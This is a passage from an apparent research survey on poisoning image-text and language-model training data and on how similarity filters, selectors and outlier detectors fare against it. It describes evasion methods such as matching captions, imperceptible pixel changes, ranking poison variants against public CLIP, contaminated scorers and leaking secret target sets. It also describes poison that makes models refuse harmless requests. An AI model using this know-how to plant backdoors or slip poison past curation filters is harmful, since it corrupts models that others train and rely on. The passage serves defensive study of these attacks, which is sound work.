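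The benchmark's filter is also much milder than the ones dataset builders use. It removes about 5% of the data, while LAION's rule removed about 90% and DataComp's best CLIP-score rule 70%. On a raw web crawl, a 5% rule would probably remove mostly ordinary bad captions and miss much of the poison. The stricter rules should catch more of it, because the poisoned pairs of Yang and colleagues scored around 0.15, well below the cutoffs of about 0.28, though scores from different versions of CLIP are only roughly comparable.

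A stricter cutoff can still concentrate the poison that passes it. After the benchmark's filter, the poisoned share of the ToxicTextCLIP dataset was about 7% of its original value. Suppose a stricter filter kept only the top 30% of pairs, and all the surviving poison was among them. The poisoned share would then be 21% of its original value, three times as high as after the benchmark's filter, even though the number of poisoned pairs would still be about 60. The stricter cutoff would probably remove many of those pairs too, since their captions still describe the wrong thing.

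## Experiments with poisoned pairs that match or are made to pass

A similarity filter catches most poisoned pairs with the wrong caption, so a sensible attacker would use captions that match the images. When researchers tested poisoned pairs of this kind, the filter usually removed little more of them than random deletion would have. Most of these attacks got through even though they weren't designed to pass a similarity filter. The idea of designing poison to evade a known filter predates CLIP, and the first thorough experiments on it used much simpler models.

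### Poison designed to satisfy a filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked linear classifiers that sort examples into two classes. Their attacker could add poisoned examples amounting to at most 3% of the clean data, and knew the clean data, the test data and the training method. Before training, the defender dropped the 5% of each class that looked most unusual under one of five rules, the first two of which Steinhardt and colleagues had also tested:

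- distance from the average of the class
- distance from that average along the line joining the two class averages
- how badly a model trained on all the data fits the example
- how far the example lies outside the few directions in which most of the data vary
- distance from the example's fifth-nearest neighbour

An attack counted as successful only if it raised the test error no matter which rule the defender used. The table gives the best result on each dataset.

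| Dataset | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.7% | almost unchanged |
| Photos of dogs and fish | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron emails, spam or not | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 29% |

The attacks got past the rules in two ways. Rules that compare an example with its neighbours accept poisoned points that sit close together, because each has the others as neighbours. Rules that use class averages don't have this weakness, but poisoning 3% of the data hardly moves an average, so the attacker can treat such a rule as a fixed boundary and search for the most damaging points inside it.

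Koh and colleagues proved that bunching the poisoned points together does not weaken the attack against two common kinds of linear classifier, provided that the filter accepts a convex region for each class. Poisoned points at just two locations can produce any model that the same number of varied points can produce.

The earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tested had been designed without considering defences, and all of them failed against these rules. Even when Koh and colleagues forced one older attack's points inside the boundaries of the first two rules, it could not raise the error on the Enron emails above 10%. A defender who tested only against older attacks would have thought the rules much safer than they were.

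The new attacks did much less damage when the defender trained with a different loss function or stopped after a single pass through the data. In those cases the rule about badly fitted examples prevented much of the harm, because it depends on the defender's own model, which the attacker had guessed wrongly. A filter that uses a public version of CLIP lacks this advantage, since its scores don't depend on the model being trained.

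These experiments used small linear models. The attacker wanted to make predictions worse overall and had 300 times as much poison as an attacker who controls one example in ten thousand. Changing a single prediction takes less poison. Koh and colleagues mention earlier work in which about 50 poisoned examples could cause an error on one chosen test example.

### Thirteen attacks that the similarity filter mostly missed

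The benchmark by Li and colleagues tests a similarity filter against poisoned pairs that match. The filter missed most of the poison in 13 of the 19 attack configurations, which are listed in the table. It removed about 5% of the clean pairs, the same share that random deletion would remove.

| Attack | Poisoned pairs removed | Clean pairs removed | Fall in attack success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
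| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 4.9% | 4.6 |
| PoisonedEncoder | 18.2% | 3.7% | 100.0 |
| BadSem | 13.2% | 4.7% | 8.4 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.1% | 4.8% | 47.7 |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 7.9% | 4.9% | −1.3 |
| CBV | 7.6% | 4.9% | 0.0 |
| TrojVLM | 6.6% | 3.5% | 35.9 |
| BadMLLM | 6.5% | 4.4% | −0.7 |
| CorruptEncoder | 6.5% | 4.9% | 0.0 |
| TokenSwap | 6.3% | 3.9% | 17.7 |
| C² | 1.1% | 5.1% | 2.0 |
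| Shadowcast | 0% | 5.2% | 0.2 |
| MP-Nav | 0% | 5.1% | 12.7 |

On average, the filter removed 8.4% of the poisoned pairs and 4.6% of the clean ones. It did clearly better than chance on BadCLIP++, PoisonedEncoder and BadSem. On C², Shadowcast and MP-Nav, it removed a smaller share of the poisoned pairs than of the clean ones, so the poisoned share of the dataset rose by 4% or 5%.

The result for MP-Nav is based on very few poisoned pairs. Every recall figure that Li and colleagues report for this attack is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 poisoned pairs. Deleting 5% of the data at random would miss all 20 more than a third of the time. The filter failed to find these pairs, but there is little reason to think it was more likely to keep them than clean pairs.

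The filter did better against BadCLIP++ than against any other attack except the odd case of PoisonedEncoder, but it still helped the defender little. The reported percentages are consistent with about 300 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 100,000, or 0.3%, of which the filter would have removed 79 and left 221. Filtering lowered the attack's success rate by less than five points, from about 90%.

Like the fall for PoisonedEncoder, the other large falls in the last column are poor evidence of protection:

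- **TrojVLM** lost 69.9 points after the detector by Huang and colleagues had removed just 4.3% of the poison. It lost exactly as much after TraceGuard had removed all of it. An attack that nearly random deletion can stop says little about any particular filter.
- **Text-Guided Backdoor** varies greatly from one training run to the next. Its success rate without any defence was 79.9% in one experiment and averaged 34% over three runs in another.
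- **MP-Nav** lost 12.7 points although the filter removed none of its poison. In a separate test, removing random clean examples reduced its success from 94% to 76%, so the loss of clean data may explain the fall.

CorruptEncoder and CBV succeeded in only 0.02% and 4.4% of cases before filtering, so filtering could barely lower their success rates. The other seven attacks all had success rates of 68% or more before filtering, and none dropped by more than 18 percentage points.

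Eight of the 13 attacks target models that describe pictures or answer questions about them, so the training text may be an answer instead of a caption. Only BadCLIP++, C² and the Text-Guided Backdoor target models that match pictures with texts. For the other five attacks on such models, the filter caught over 90% of the poison. The evidence that matching pairs defeat the filter in CLIP-style training therefore comes from only a few attacks, but an attacker can choose one of them.

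### Why the scores look ordinary

Some of these attacks keep picture and text in agreement by using plausible text. BadCLIP, for example, puts a visual trigger in pictures with natural captions, much like the marked windmill in the four-pair example. Others hide part of the attack in the picture, as the Text-Guided Backdoor does by combining an ordinary word with pixel changes too small to alter what the picture shows.

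Shadowcast and MP-Nav choose concepts that a model can confuse and train it to treat one as the other, using pairs that each look reasonable on their own. The Concept-Guided Backdoor needs no added mark because its trigger is something that already occurs in natural pictures. The model learns to add the attacker's phrase whenever that thing appears. TokenSwap exchanges the roles of words in a sentence, so "a dog chasing a cat" might become "a cat chasing a dog". All the right words are still there, which would explain why the similarity score hardly changes.

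If a strong attack required poorly matched pairs, its pairs should score lower than those of a weak attack. Li and colleagues tested five attacks at three strengths, keeping the number of poisoned pairs the same. They set a CLIP-score threshold that flagged 5% of the clean pairs and counted how many of the full-strength poisoned pairs it caught.

| Attack | Success, weak version | Success, medium version | Success, full strength | Full-strength poison caught |
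|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 8.0% | 35.0% | 69.8% | 2% |
| Shadowcast | 10.0% | 55.0% | 97.2% | 2% |
| MP-Nav | 9.0% | 47.0% | 94.3% | 10% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.4% | 55.9% | 79.9% | 12% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 10.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% | 13% |

The score caught at most 13% of the poison, even though four of the five attacks succeeded about 80% of the time or more. The experiment shows that an attack can be strong without a visible drop in its scores. This may not hold for every strong attack, because Li and colleagues picked attacks that keep each pair plausible.

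A stricter threshold would probably leave fewer poisoned pairs but nearly the same share of poison in the data for four of the attacks. Li and colleagues also report the gap between the typical poisoned and clean scores, measured in interquartile ranges (the width of the middle half of the clean scores). For these four attacks, the gap was at most 0.13. A filter that kept the top 30% of such data would probably remove slightly over 70% of the poison along with 70% of the clean pairs.

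Shadowcast's median score, by contrast, lay 0.55 interquartile ranges below the clean median. If the clean scores are roughly symmetric, a cutoff that removed the lowest quarter of the clean pairs would have removed more than half of Shadowcast's pairs. So the benchmark's 0% doesn't mean these pairs would survive a filter as strict as LAION's.

### Logos in correctly captioned pictures

In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) blended a logo into existing images, for instance on a backpack, and left the captions unchanged. An image generator trained on the result added the logo to new images even though the prompts did not mention it. In a second version, the attacker limits the effect to prompts that contain a certain phrase or object. The table shows how often the logo appeared when the attacker had poisoned part of a collection of high-quality generated images.

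| Share of pictures with the logo | Any prompt | Prompts with "4K, high quality" | Prompts about backpacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | not reported | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | not reported | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | not reported | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | not reported | not reported |
| 100% | 45.0% | not reported | not reported |

Adding the logo changed the CLIP score between picture and caption by only 0.008 on average. Jang and colleagues conclude that the attack can easily bypass a CLIP filter if the attacker starts from pairs with high scores. They infer this from the score changes and do not report running such a filter on the poisoned data.

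The score cutoffs that Gadre and colleagues published for the DataComp pool allow a rough check of the inference by Jang and colleagues. Judging by these cutoffs, about one in seven of the pairs that a top-30% filter keeps score less than 0.008 above its threshold. Even if every altered picture lost 0.008, the filter would remove only about a seventh of the pairs that would have passed unaltered. The inference therefore seems right, although it would be easy to test with the actual filter.

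Jang and colleagues also showed people 25 poisoned and 25 original pictures, and few people rejected the poisoned ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o model rejected poisoned and original pictures about equally often.

The amounts of poison are not tiny. In Jang and colleagues' scenario, the attacker publishes an entire dataset for others to download, and so may control all of it. The lowest share they tested, 1%, had little effect, though it is a hundred times one in ten thousand. But 1% of all pictures may be a large part of the backpack pictures, and for a rarer object, far less poison would make up the same share of that object's pictures.

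### False captions from the dataset builder's own captioner

Many developers of image generators no longer use text from web pages as captions. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 generators and found usable documentation for ten. Every documented model since DALL-E 3 in 2023 used captions from a vision-language model. These replace the original captions, so an attacker can't succeed just by writing a false one.

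Wu and colleagues therefore attacked the captioner. Their attacker slightly changes the pixels in a picture of a statue, for example, so that the captioner describes a cat. The picture still looks normal, and the attacker doesn't have to supply false text because the dataset builder's own software writes it. With three public captioners, the attack worked on 71% to 73% of the pictures in one collection and 89% to 93% in another. It also worked more than 73% of the time on commercial captioners from Google and Microsoft, whose internals the attacker could not inspect.

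The similarity figures in this study can easily mislead because they come from comparing the false caption with unaltered pictures, while a similarity filter would compare it with the altered picture. When the attack worked, the false caption was 90% to 97% as similar to a real picture of the false subject as that picture's own caption was. Its similarity to the original picture was only 4% to 6% of the normal value. The poisoned pair should pass the filter if the pixel changes fool the filter's scoring model as well as the captioner. If they fool only the captioner, the filter should remove the pair, because it would score like a picture of a statue with a caption about a cat.

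Wu and colleagues then trained generators on the mislabelled pairs. They put 125 poisoned pairs for each of 25 subjects into a dataset of 12,500, so the poison for each subject made up 1% of the data and all the poison made up 25%. When prompted for a poisoned subject, versions of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 generator failed to draw it 88% to 98% of the time, compared with about 9% for a clean model. A failure is any picture that a CLIP model does not recognise as the requested subject, whether or not it shows what the attacker wanted. Even 25 poisoned pairs per subject, or 0.2% of the data, produced a failure rate above 60%.

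These counts include only pictures that the captioner mislabeled. If the attack works on 72% of pictures, an attacker needs to publish about 174 to obtain 125 poisoned pairs.

Wu and colleagues also trained one smaller generator from scratch on about 500,000 pairs. Each of the 25 subjects had 500 poisoned pairs, or 0.1% of the data, and the failure rate was 97%. Even one subject's share is ten times that of an attacker who supplies one pair in ten thousand.

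Simple changes to the pictures before captioning disrupted most of these attacks, but Wu and colleagues could make the attacks' pixel changes robust enough to survive. A more powerful method of cleaning pictures also worked, but it made the captions worse.

### Does passing cost an attack its strength?

A defender might accept that some poison gets through and still hope that having to look ordinary has weakened it.

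To judge this reply, we need to know what each attack had to pass. The attacks by Koh and colleagues had to satisfy stated rules, and those by Wu and colleagues had to fool a captioner. Jang and colleagues wanted pictures that people would not notice. Li and colleagues followed the published versions of their 19 attacks and describe no extra step to get them past the similarity filter. The 13 attacks in the table happened to pass that filter, so their survival rates are not the best an attacker could achieve.

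Several results do suggest that attacks become weaker when they are made harder to detect. With 1% poison, the error on photos of dogs and fish was about 5% under the second rule of Koh and colleagues and 8% without it. Wu and colleagues found that pixel changes an eighth as large, and so harder to see, moved the captions much less towards the false subject. When Li and colleagues altered three attacks to evade TraceGuard, two lost most of their strength in the versions with altered pictures, but the third could evade it without becoming weaker.

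*Winter Soldier* (2025), a study of poisoned text for language models, found that a classifier that rates text quality caught all of the poison, but the researchers had not tried to make the poison inconspicuous. Like Koh and colleagues' tests of older attacks, the study shows that a filter can stop an attacker who ignores it. It does not provide further support here because it did not measure how much strength the attack would have lost by hiding.

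Other results suggest that poisoned pairs can be made to pass the filter with little or no loss in the attack's effect. The Concept-Guided Backdoor succeeded every time at full strength, with scores that hardly differed from clean ones. Wu and colleagues compared their altered pictures with unaltered ones that had false captions. The altered pictures did more harm to Stable Diffusion 2.1 (95% against 85%) and about the same to two larger generators. The researchers suggest that the pixel changes make the pairs harder for the generator to fit, so each pair changes it more.

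The attacker in BadCLIP++ could score all 300 poisoned pairs in advance with a public version of CLIP and leave out the 79 or so that would fail the filter. By a rough estimate, the attacker would need to prepare about 407 pairs, or 36% more, to have 300 that pass. The low-scoring pairs do not seem to have been essential, since the attack remained almost as successful after the filter had removed those 79. A stricter cutoff would raise the number of pairs to prepare, but choosing among candidates would not require changing the attack itself.

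Some of the success rates may overstate what an attacker can do with data alone. In their original form, TrojVLM and TokenSwap also change the training loss, which someone who only publishes web pages cannot do. Jang and colleagues note that many earlier backdoors in image generators likewise relied on access to the model's weights or internal workings. The benchmark's recall figures do not have this problem, because the filter scores the pairs before training.

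How much an attack is weakened by having to pass the filter probably depends on whether it needs mismatched images and captions. An attack that makes a model call one particular lighthouse a windmill needs them, and the filter caught all of Carlini and Terzis's targeted poison. A backdoor triggered by a mark in the picture can use true captions, but this may weaken it. If every marked picture really shows a windmill, the model can match the caption without using the mark, and may learn the mark only weakly.

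To measure how many more poisoned pairs a similarity filter forces an attacker to use, an experiment would have to raise the cutoff step by step for a single attack and count the pairs needed at each step for the same success rate. The benchmark kept the cutoff fixed and did not adapt the attacks to it, so it can show that strong attacks pass a mild filter but not how quickly they weaken as the filter gets stricter.

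## Attacks on the scoring model and on the selection rule

The attacks described so far did not tamper with the scoring model and relied on pairs that it already scored highly. An attacker can also make the score wrong, either by altering an image so that its embedding changes but its appearance does not, or by planting a false association in the scoring model. Even a sound scoring model can favour poisoned examples if the attacker prepares many versions of each one and submits those that rank highest.

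### Moving a picture's embedding without changing how it looks

Pixel changes that people don't notice can greatly change a neural network's output. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) used this to match pictures with false texts. They assigned each of 100 ImageNet pictures a random wrong category and adjusted the pixels until the picture's embedding lay close to that of the category's name. They attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two models that extend CLIP to sound and other kinds of data. The table shows the average similarity scores. The attacker could change each of a pixel's colour values, which run from 0 to 255, by at most the stated number of steps.

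| Picture and text | ImageBind | AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture, true text | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Unaltered picture, false text | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Changed by up to 1 step, false text | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Changed by up to 4 steps, false text | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Changed by up to 16 steps, false text | 0.96 | 0.78 |

With changes of a single step, the false text scored about twice as high as the true one. This is possible because even a true text scores far below 1, so a false text can score much higher. ImageBind gives true pairs about the same scores as CLIP does, so a cutoff near 0.28 would accept most of the altered pictures. Mismatched pairs that a similarity filter normally catches, such as a lighthouse captioned as a windmill, could then pass.

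A filter could also reject pairs with suspiciously high scores, since only 1% of DataComp's pairs score above 0.384 under ViT-B/32. But an attacker can avoid such high scores by altering each picture less. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues stopped altering each picture once ImageBind assigned it to the false category, and the average score was 0.26, slightly below that of true pairs.

It is less clear what a new model would learn from such a pair. If the alteration affects only the scoring model, the new model trains on an ordinary lighthouse picture with a false caption, as the attacker intends. If the alteration also affects the new model, the picture and text already match, so the new model learns little from the pair. The new model might also connect "windmill" with the pixel pattern instead of the lighthouse, in which case it would still name the unaltered photograph correctly.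 Zhang and colleagues attacked finished models and did not train new ones on the altered pictures. The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained image generators and found that altered pictures did at least about as much harm as unaltered ones with false captions.

### Models the attacker cannot inspect

To alter a picture efficiently, the attacker needs the scoring model's weights or a good substitute. Zhang and colleagues tested how often alterations made for one model also caused a second model to assign the picture to the false category. Every alteration worked between ImageBind and an OpenCLIP model that both use vision transformers. About 90% worked between AudioCLIP and an OpenCLIP model that both use ResNet, an older design. At most 1% worked across the two designs.

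The attacker can get around this gap by optimising a picture against several models at once. Alterations optimised against both OpenCLIP models worked on ImageBind every time and on AudioCLIP 90% of the time. These cases favour the attacker because ImageBind and AudioCLIP both started from CLIP models. The AudioCLIP figure also comes from a partly trained version that was still close to CLIP, and the alterations failed on the final version.

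Amazon's Titan embedding model is a harder test because its weights are secret. Only 3% of the alterations made with public models worked on it. The success rate rose to 42% when the attacker could also submit pictures to Titan and see the results, which took about 18,000 queries and cost about a dollar per picture. A dataset builder with a private filter need not let outsiders query it, so the 3% figure is more relevant to that case.

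An attack may transfer better to an unseen scoring model if the attacker develops it on more substitute models. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) describes a single pattern of pixel changes that can be added to any picture to mislead CLIP models the attacker never inspected. The pattern transferred better as the pool of public CLIP encoders used to develop it grew from 16 to 32 to 64. An attacker can therefore use one pattern for a whole set of poisoned pictures, although the repetition might make them easier to find.

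### What robust encoders recover

A simple defence is to compress each picture as a JPEG before scoring it, which destroys much of the fine pattern. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, this reduced the attack's success on ImageBind from 100% to 5%. When the attacker prepared for the compression, success rose to 88%. The compressed pictures then scored 0.40 with the false text, higher than the 0.29 of true pairs.

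Another check compares a picture's embedding with those of slightly cropped, blurred or recoloured copies. Ordinary pictures had an average similarity of 0.88 to their copies, and altered ones only 0.37. Altered pictures prepared for JPEG compression reached 0.78, close enough to overlap with ordinary ones. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, instead use a generative model to redraw the picture several times and combine the results. They report that this brings the attack's success on ImageBind close to zero, but the JPEG result suggests that any such defence should be tested against an attacker who knows about it.

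A more thorough remedy is to retrain the encoder. A method called FARE starts from an ordinary image encoder f₀ and trains a new one, f, to minimise

max over changes δ of at most r per pixel: ‖f₀(x) − f(x + δ)‖².

At each step, the training procedure searches for the small change to a picture that moves its embedding furthest, then adjusts f to bring the altered picture's embedding back to where f₀ put the unaltered one. Because the embeddings of unaltered pictures stay roughly in place, the new encoder still works with the old text encoder.

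Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested robust encoders on a real filtering task. LAION had removed 176 million images using a small classifier that detected sexually explicit content from CLIP embeddings. The classifier caught 99.6% of unsafe test images. It caught only 28.2% after an attacker who knew the CLIP model but not the classifier changed each pixel by up to 8 steps. An attacker who knew both got every image through. A detector that used a robust encoder to compare images with labelled examples caught 98.4% before the attack and 82.8% after it.

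Rejecting a picture if either detector flagged it raised the second figure to at least 91%, but also increased the share of safe pictures rejected from about 2% to 10%. Builders who already discard most of their pool might accept that. However, the test only covered similarity between pictures, and Croce and colleagues leave matching pictures with text to future work.

Captions are vulnerable too. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained robust text encoders by a similar method, changing characters instead of pixels. The table gives the accuracy of one CLIP model, ViT-L/14, at classifying ImageNet pictures and sorting news articles by topic. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 2 steps, or one character per text.

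| Encoders | Pictures | Pictures, attacked | News | News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Robust for pictures | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Robust for both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

The robust encoders lose 3.8 points of accuracy on ordinary pictures here, 0.4 points with a larger model and 5.8 with another. A dataset builder can't infer from these losses how much worse the filter would become, because Fang and colleagues found that a model's ImageNet accuracy poorly predicts how well it selects data. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and did not test attacks that change picture and text together. Someone who publishes web pages controls both, and can rewrite the whole caption instead of changing one character.

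### A scoring model that has learned the attacker's association

A similarity filter rejects a photo of a lighthouse captioned as a windmill because its scoring model has learned to tell the two apart. If that model had been trained on poisoned web data, it might have learned to match the photo to the false caption. It would then give the pair a high score, and the filter would keep the poisoned pair in the data used to train every later model.

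Part of this chain is well supported. Carlini and Terzis showed that CLIP can learn a false association from a handful of pairs, and the birthday cakes that Huang and colleagues found in Conceptual Captions suggest that released models have learned such associations by accident. Anyone can download the OpenCLIP model with the cake shortcut and use it to score data. An attacker may not need to plant data on the web, because Huang and colleagues also describe a backdoor attack in which the attacker controls the training and then publishes the model for others to download. A dataset builder who chose such a model as a filter would import its backdoor.

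It is only an inference that the filter would then approve the attacker's pairs. In a backdoor test, the attack succeeds if a marked picture is closer to the attacker's caption than to any alternative, but a filter compares the score with a fixed cutoff. A marked picture could score 0.24 with "a windmill" and at most 0.20 with everything else, which would be a successful backdoor but would fail a cutoff of 0.28. Huang and colleagues did not use the affected models as filters, and the contaminated scoring models that Fang and colleagues tested had learned from ordinary web noise, not from an attack. A direct test would take little compute. It would score the same marked pairs with an affected model and a clean one, and count how many pass in each case.

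The risk also depends on when the scoring model was trained and on what data. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, so pages published now cannot affect its original weights, but they can affect newer scoring models trained on recent web data. The arrangement Pareek and colleagues analyse is the most exposed, because the teacher is trained on half of the pool that supplies the pairs to be filtered, and the attacker's pairs reach it before any filter has removed them.

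A contaminated scoring model would help an attacker mainly with mismatched pairs, since matching ones tend to pass anyway. In principle, the attacker could use matching pairs to contaminate the model. Correctly captioned pictures of windmills with a printed mark could pass a clean filter and lead the next scoring model to associate the mark with windmills. That model might then accept a marked picture of something else with a windmill caption. For this to work, the dataset builder would have to train a new scoring model on data that include the first batch, and the association would have to be strong enough to lift later pairs over the cutoff.

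### Selectors that concentrate poison

The most direct measurement of a selector raising the share of poisoned data comes from work on language models. Developers fine-tune these models on instruction-response pairs and often use an automatic selector to keep only the highest-scoring pairs. Ren and colleagues studied the case where one supplier of these pairs is malicious.

In the main experiments, poisoned records made up 6% to 10% of the data, and the selector kept the top 15% of records. The poison taught the model to refuse harmless requests, state false facts or write insecure code. The six selectors included IFD, which scores records by difficulty; LESS, which estimates their influence on the model; and DEITA and AlpaGasus, which rate their quality. The attacker could not see which records the selector kept, but could score candidates with a copy of the selector. For each instruction,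 the attacker prepared several responses with the same harmful content and submitted the one with the highest score.

For IFD and the refusal poison, this choice raised the enrichment factor from 1.21 to 6.07. The maximum is 6.67 for a selector that keeps 15% of its records. The share of the poison that the selector kept therefore rose from 18% to 91%, and more than half of the selected records were poisoned. The fine-tuned model refused 94% of harmless test requests, compared with 0% after clean training. Its general capability score fell only from 73.2 to 73.0, so a developer who monitored capability alone would have missed the attack.

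Similar enrichment can cause very different amounts of harm. With LESS, adaptation raised the enrichment factor from 1.85 to 5.18, but the model refused only 19% of requests. Selecting the same number of records at random reduced the enrichment factor to 1.11 and the refusal rate to 1%, so the harm in this case depended on the selector.

The false-fact experiments also suggest that the share of poisoned examples matters more than their number. Training on all 5,500 records, of which 500 (9%) were poisoned, lowered the score on a truthfulness test by 3.4 points. Training on the 825 records that IFD selected, of which 200 (24%) were poisoned, lowered it by 6.2 points. However, each figure averages only three training runs, and the smaller drop was not statistically significant. In a single further run, 200 poisoned records drawn at random did as much damage as the 200 that IFD had chosen, so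 IFD apparently did harm by admitting a larger share of poison rather than by finding the most harmful records.

No selector was safe against everything. The table gives the enrichment factors after adaptation.

| What the poison teaches | Selectors that concentrated it | Selectors that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | IFD (6.07), LESS (5.18) | DEITA (0.93) |
| False facts | IFD (3.63), DEITA (3.59) | AlpaGasus (0.17), LESS (0.09) |
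| Insecure code | DEITA (6.67) | IFD (0) |

DEITA kept all 93 insecure-code records, and IFD kept none. With the refusal poison, the results were reversed, or nearly so. DEITA's factor of 0.93 is also less reassuring than it looks, because the same poison had a factor of only 0.27 before the attacker adapted it. Replacing a vulnerable selector with an immune one therefore protects only against poison the defender has anticipated, which is why Ren and colleagues propose requiring two dissimilar selectors to agree.

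They also varied the amount of false-fact poison, using IFD with a 32-billion-parameter scoring model and keeping the top 5% of the data. Multiplying each enrichment factor by 5% gives the share of the poison that survived, and multiplying the same factor by the original contamination gives the contamination after filtering.

| Poison in the pool | Enrichment | Share of the poison kept | Poison in the selected data |
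|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.04 | 35% | 70% |
| 1% | 10.78 | 54% | 11% |
| 0.5% | 12.81 | 64% | 6% |

Poisoned records compete with one another for the few places, so the cutoff rises as their number grows. When poison is rare, the cutoff stays close to its value for clean data and a larger share of the poison gets through. Enrichment should therefore stay high for an attacker who controls one record in ten thousand, although it cannot exceed 20 under this rule. Ren and colleagues trained no models at these lower rates, so the table shows how much poison the selector admits but not how that poison would affect a trained model.

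The mechanism is the main lesson for filters that compare images with text, since anyone can use a public CLIP model to rank several versions of an image-text pair and submit the one that scores highest. How well these filters work also depends on the kind of poison. Li and colleagues' similarity filter removed nearly all of the poison in some attacks and almost none in others.

The damage carries over less well to web data. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on hundreds of records, and in the harmful cases a quarter to more than half of those records were poisoned. LAION's filter could raise an attacker's share from one web pair in ten thousand to at most one in a thousand, so the attacker would still have to target something rare.

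### Whether it helps to keep the filter secret

A dataset builder could keep the scoring model private so that attackers cannot compute scores in advance. This probably helps against altered pictures, as the 3% success rate on Titan suggests. It may help less against poison that is merely well chosen. Ren and colleagues found that poison prepared with an 8-billion-parameter model still reached an enrichment of 7.07 with a 32-billion-parameter one. But both models came from the same family, and the study excluded entirely private selectors.

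Some filters also use a target set, a collection of examples that the selected data should resemble. In Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), *Curation Leaks*, the researchers tried to find out which pictures were in a secret target set. The simpler of the two selection rules they attacked gives each public picture x the score

s(x) = max over target pictures t of cos(f(x), f(t)),

so the score depends only on the most similar target picture. An attacker who knows the public pool, the rule and a list of possible target pictures can work out which ones would explain the published scores. With 1,000 target pictures from CIFAR-10, the attack identified 98.4% of them while wrongly accusing 1% of the pictures that were not in the set.

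Even when the scores were withheld, the attack could use the list of selected pictures alone to recover every target picture that was the nearest match for at least one public picture. The number exposed depends on the data, because 34% of the target pictures in one collection were not the nearest match for any public picture, compared with 98% in another.

Publishing only the trained model still leaked information about which pictures were in the set. Wahdany and colleagues added pictures that the rule would probably select from the pool only if a particular target picture was present, and gave them unrelated captions, such as one about ratatouille. The false captions did not affect selection because the rule uses only the pictures. If the trained model showed a trace of the caption, the target picture had probably been in the set. This identified up to 21.4% of target pictures at the same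 1% false-alarm rate. To save computing time, the researchers usually checked only whether the rule had selected the added pairs. In separate training runs, they confirmed that five such pairs left a measurable trace in a model trained on a million, so even a few poisoned pairs can affect a model if they pass the filter.

Adding random noise during selection can provide differential privacy, a formal guarantee that no single target picture changes the outcome much. In the CIFAR-10 test, a strict version reduced the attack's success from 98.4% to 1.1%, about what guessing would achieve. But the guarantee protects individual pictures, and a poisoner may only need to know what kind of picture the filter favours. Wahdany and colleagues also used a public CLIP model for the embeddings, so their results don't show whether an attacker could reconstruct a secret scoring model. A published dataset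 might also help an attacker do that, because it contains millions of examples the filter accepted.

Keeping the scoring model secret helps least against poison that can score well without exploiting the model's flaws. Correctly captioned images of windmills with a printed mark should score well under any model that recognises windmills, even if the attacker has never seen its weights.

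## Filters that compare many examples, sources or selectors

The printed mark on correctly captioned windmill pictures stands out only when a filter compares the pictures with each other or with the rest of the data. Researchers have built defences that compare neighbouring examples, suppliers of data, different selectors, or many models trained on separate parts of the data. In tests, the best of these defences catch far more poison than a similarity filter, but most of the tests used much more poison than one pair in ten thousand.

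### Poisoned pictures as outliers

Huang and colleagues found the birthday cakes in Conceptual Captions with a detector that looks for pictures in unusually empty regions of the embedding space. It works as follows:

1. Train a CLIP model on the untrusted data, including any poison.
2. Draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs and compute their embeddings.
3. For each picture x, measure the distance d(x) to its 16th-nearest neighbour among the batch's other pictures and texts.
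4. Divide d(x) by the same distance for each of the 16 neighbours, and average the 16 ratios.

An average well above 1 means that the picture has much more empty space around it than its neighbours have around them.

This detector finds backdoors even though a model that has learned a trigger places all the marked pictures close together, because it looks for neighbours only within a randomly sampled batch. If 0.01% of the pairs are poisoned, a batch contains 0.2 of them on average, so a marked picture is usually the only one in its batch, and its nearest neighbours are distant clean pairs. A low contamination fraction therefore doesn't hurt the detector, as long as the model has learned the trigger. At 10% poison, a marked picture's nearest neighbours are other marked pictures, and the detector did only somewhat better than chance until Huang and colleagues raised the number of neighbours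 from 16 to 256.

They tested the method on 2.3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, using a refined score that accounts for how the data are spread locally. They then removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and trained a new model on the rest.

| Attack | Poison | Clean pairs flagged when catching 95% of the poison | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack on one picture | 0.01% | 0.06% | 100% | 0% |
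| Patch, false captions | 0.01% | 0.28% | 100% | 0% |
| Patch, true captions | 0.07% | 11.5% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Photo filter as trigger | 0.1% | 0.27% | 78.7% | 9.6% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 4.3% | 74.7% | 15.0% |

The third row is the most encouraging, because similarity scores give no grounds for rejecting a marked picture with a true caption. ImageNet accuracy changed by less than one point in all five cases.

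These results come from ResNet-50 models. With a vision transformer, the filter had to flag about 80% of the clean pairs to catch 95% of the marked pictures with true captions. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest filtering with a ResNet-50 and then training any model on the cleaned data.

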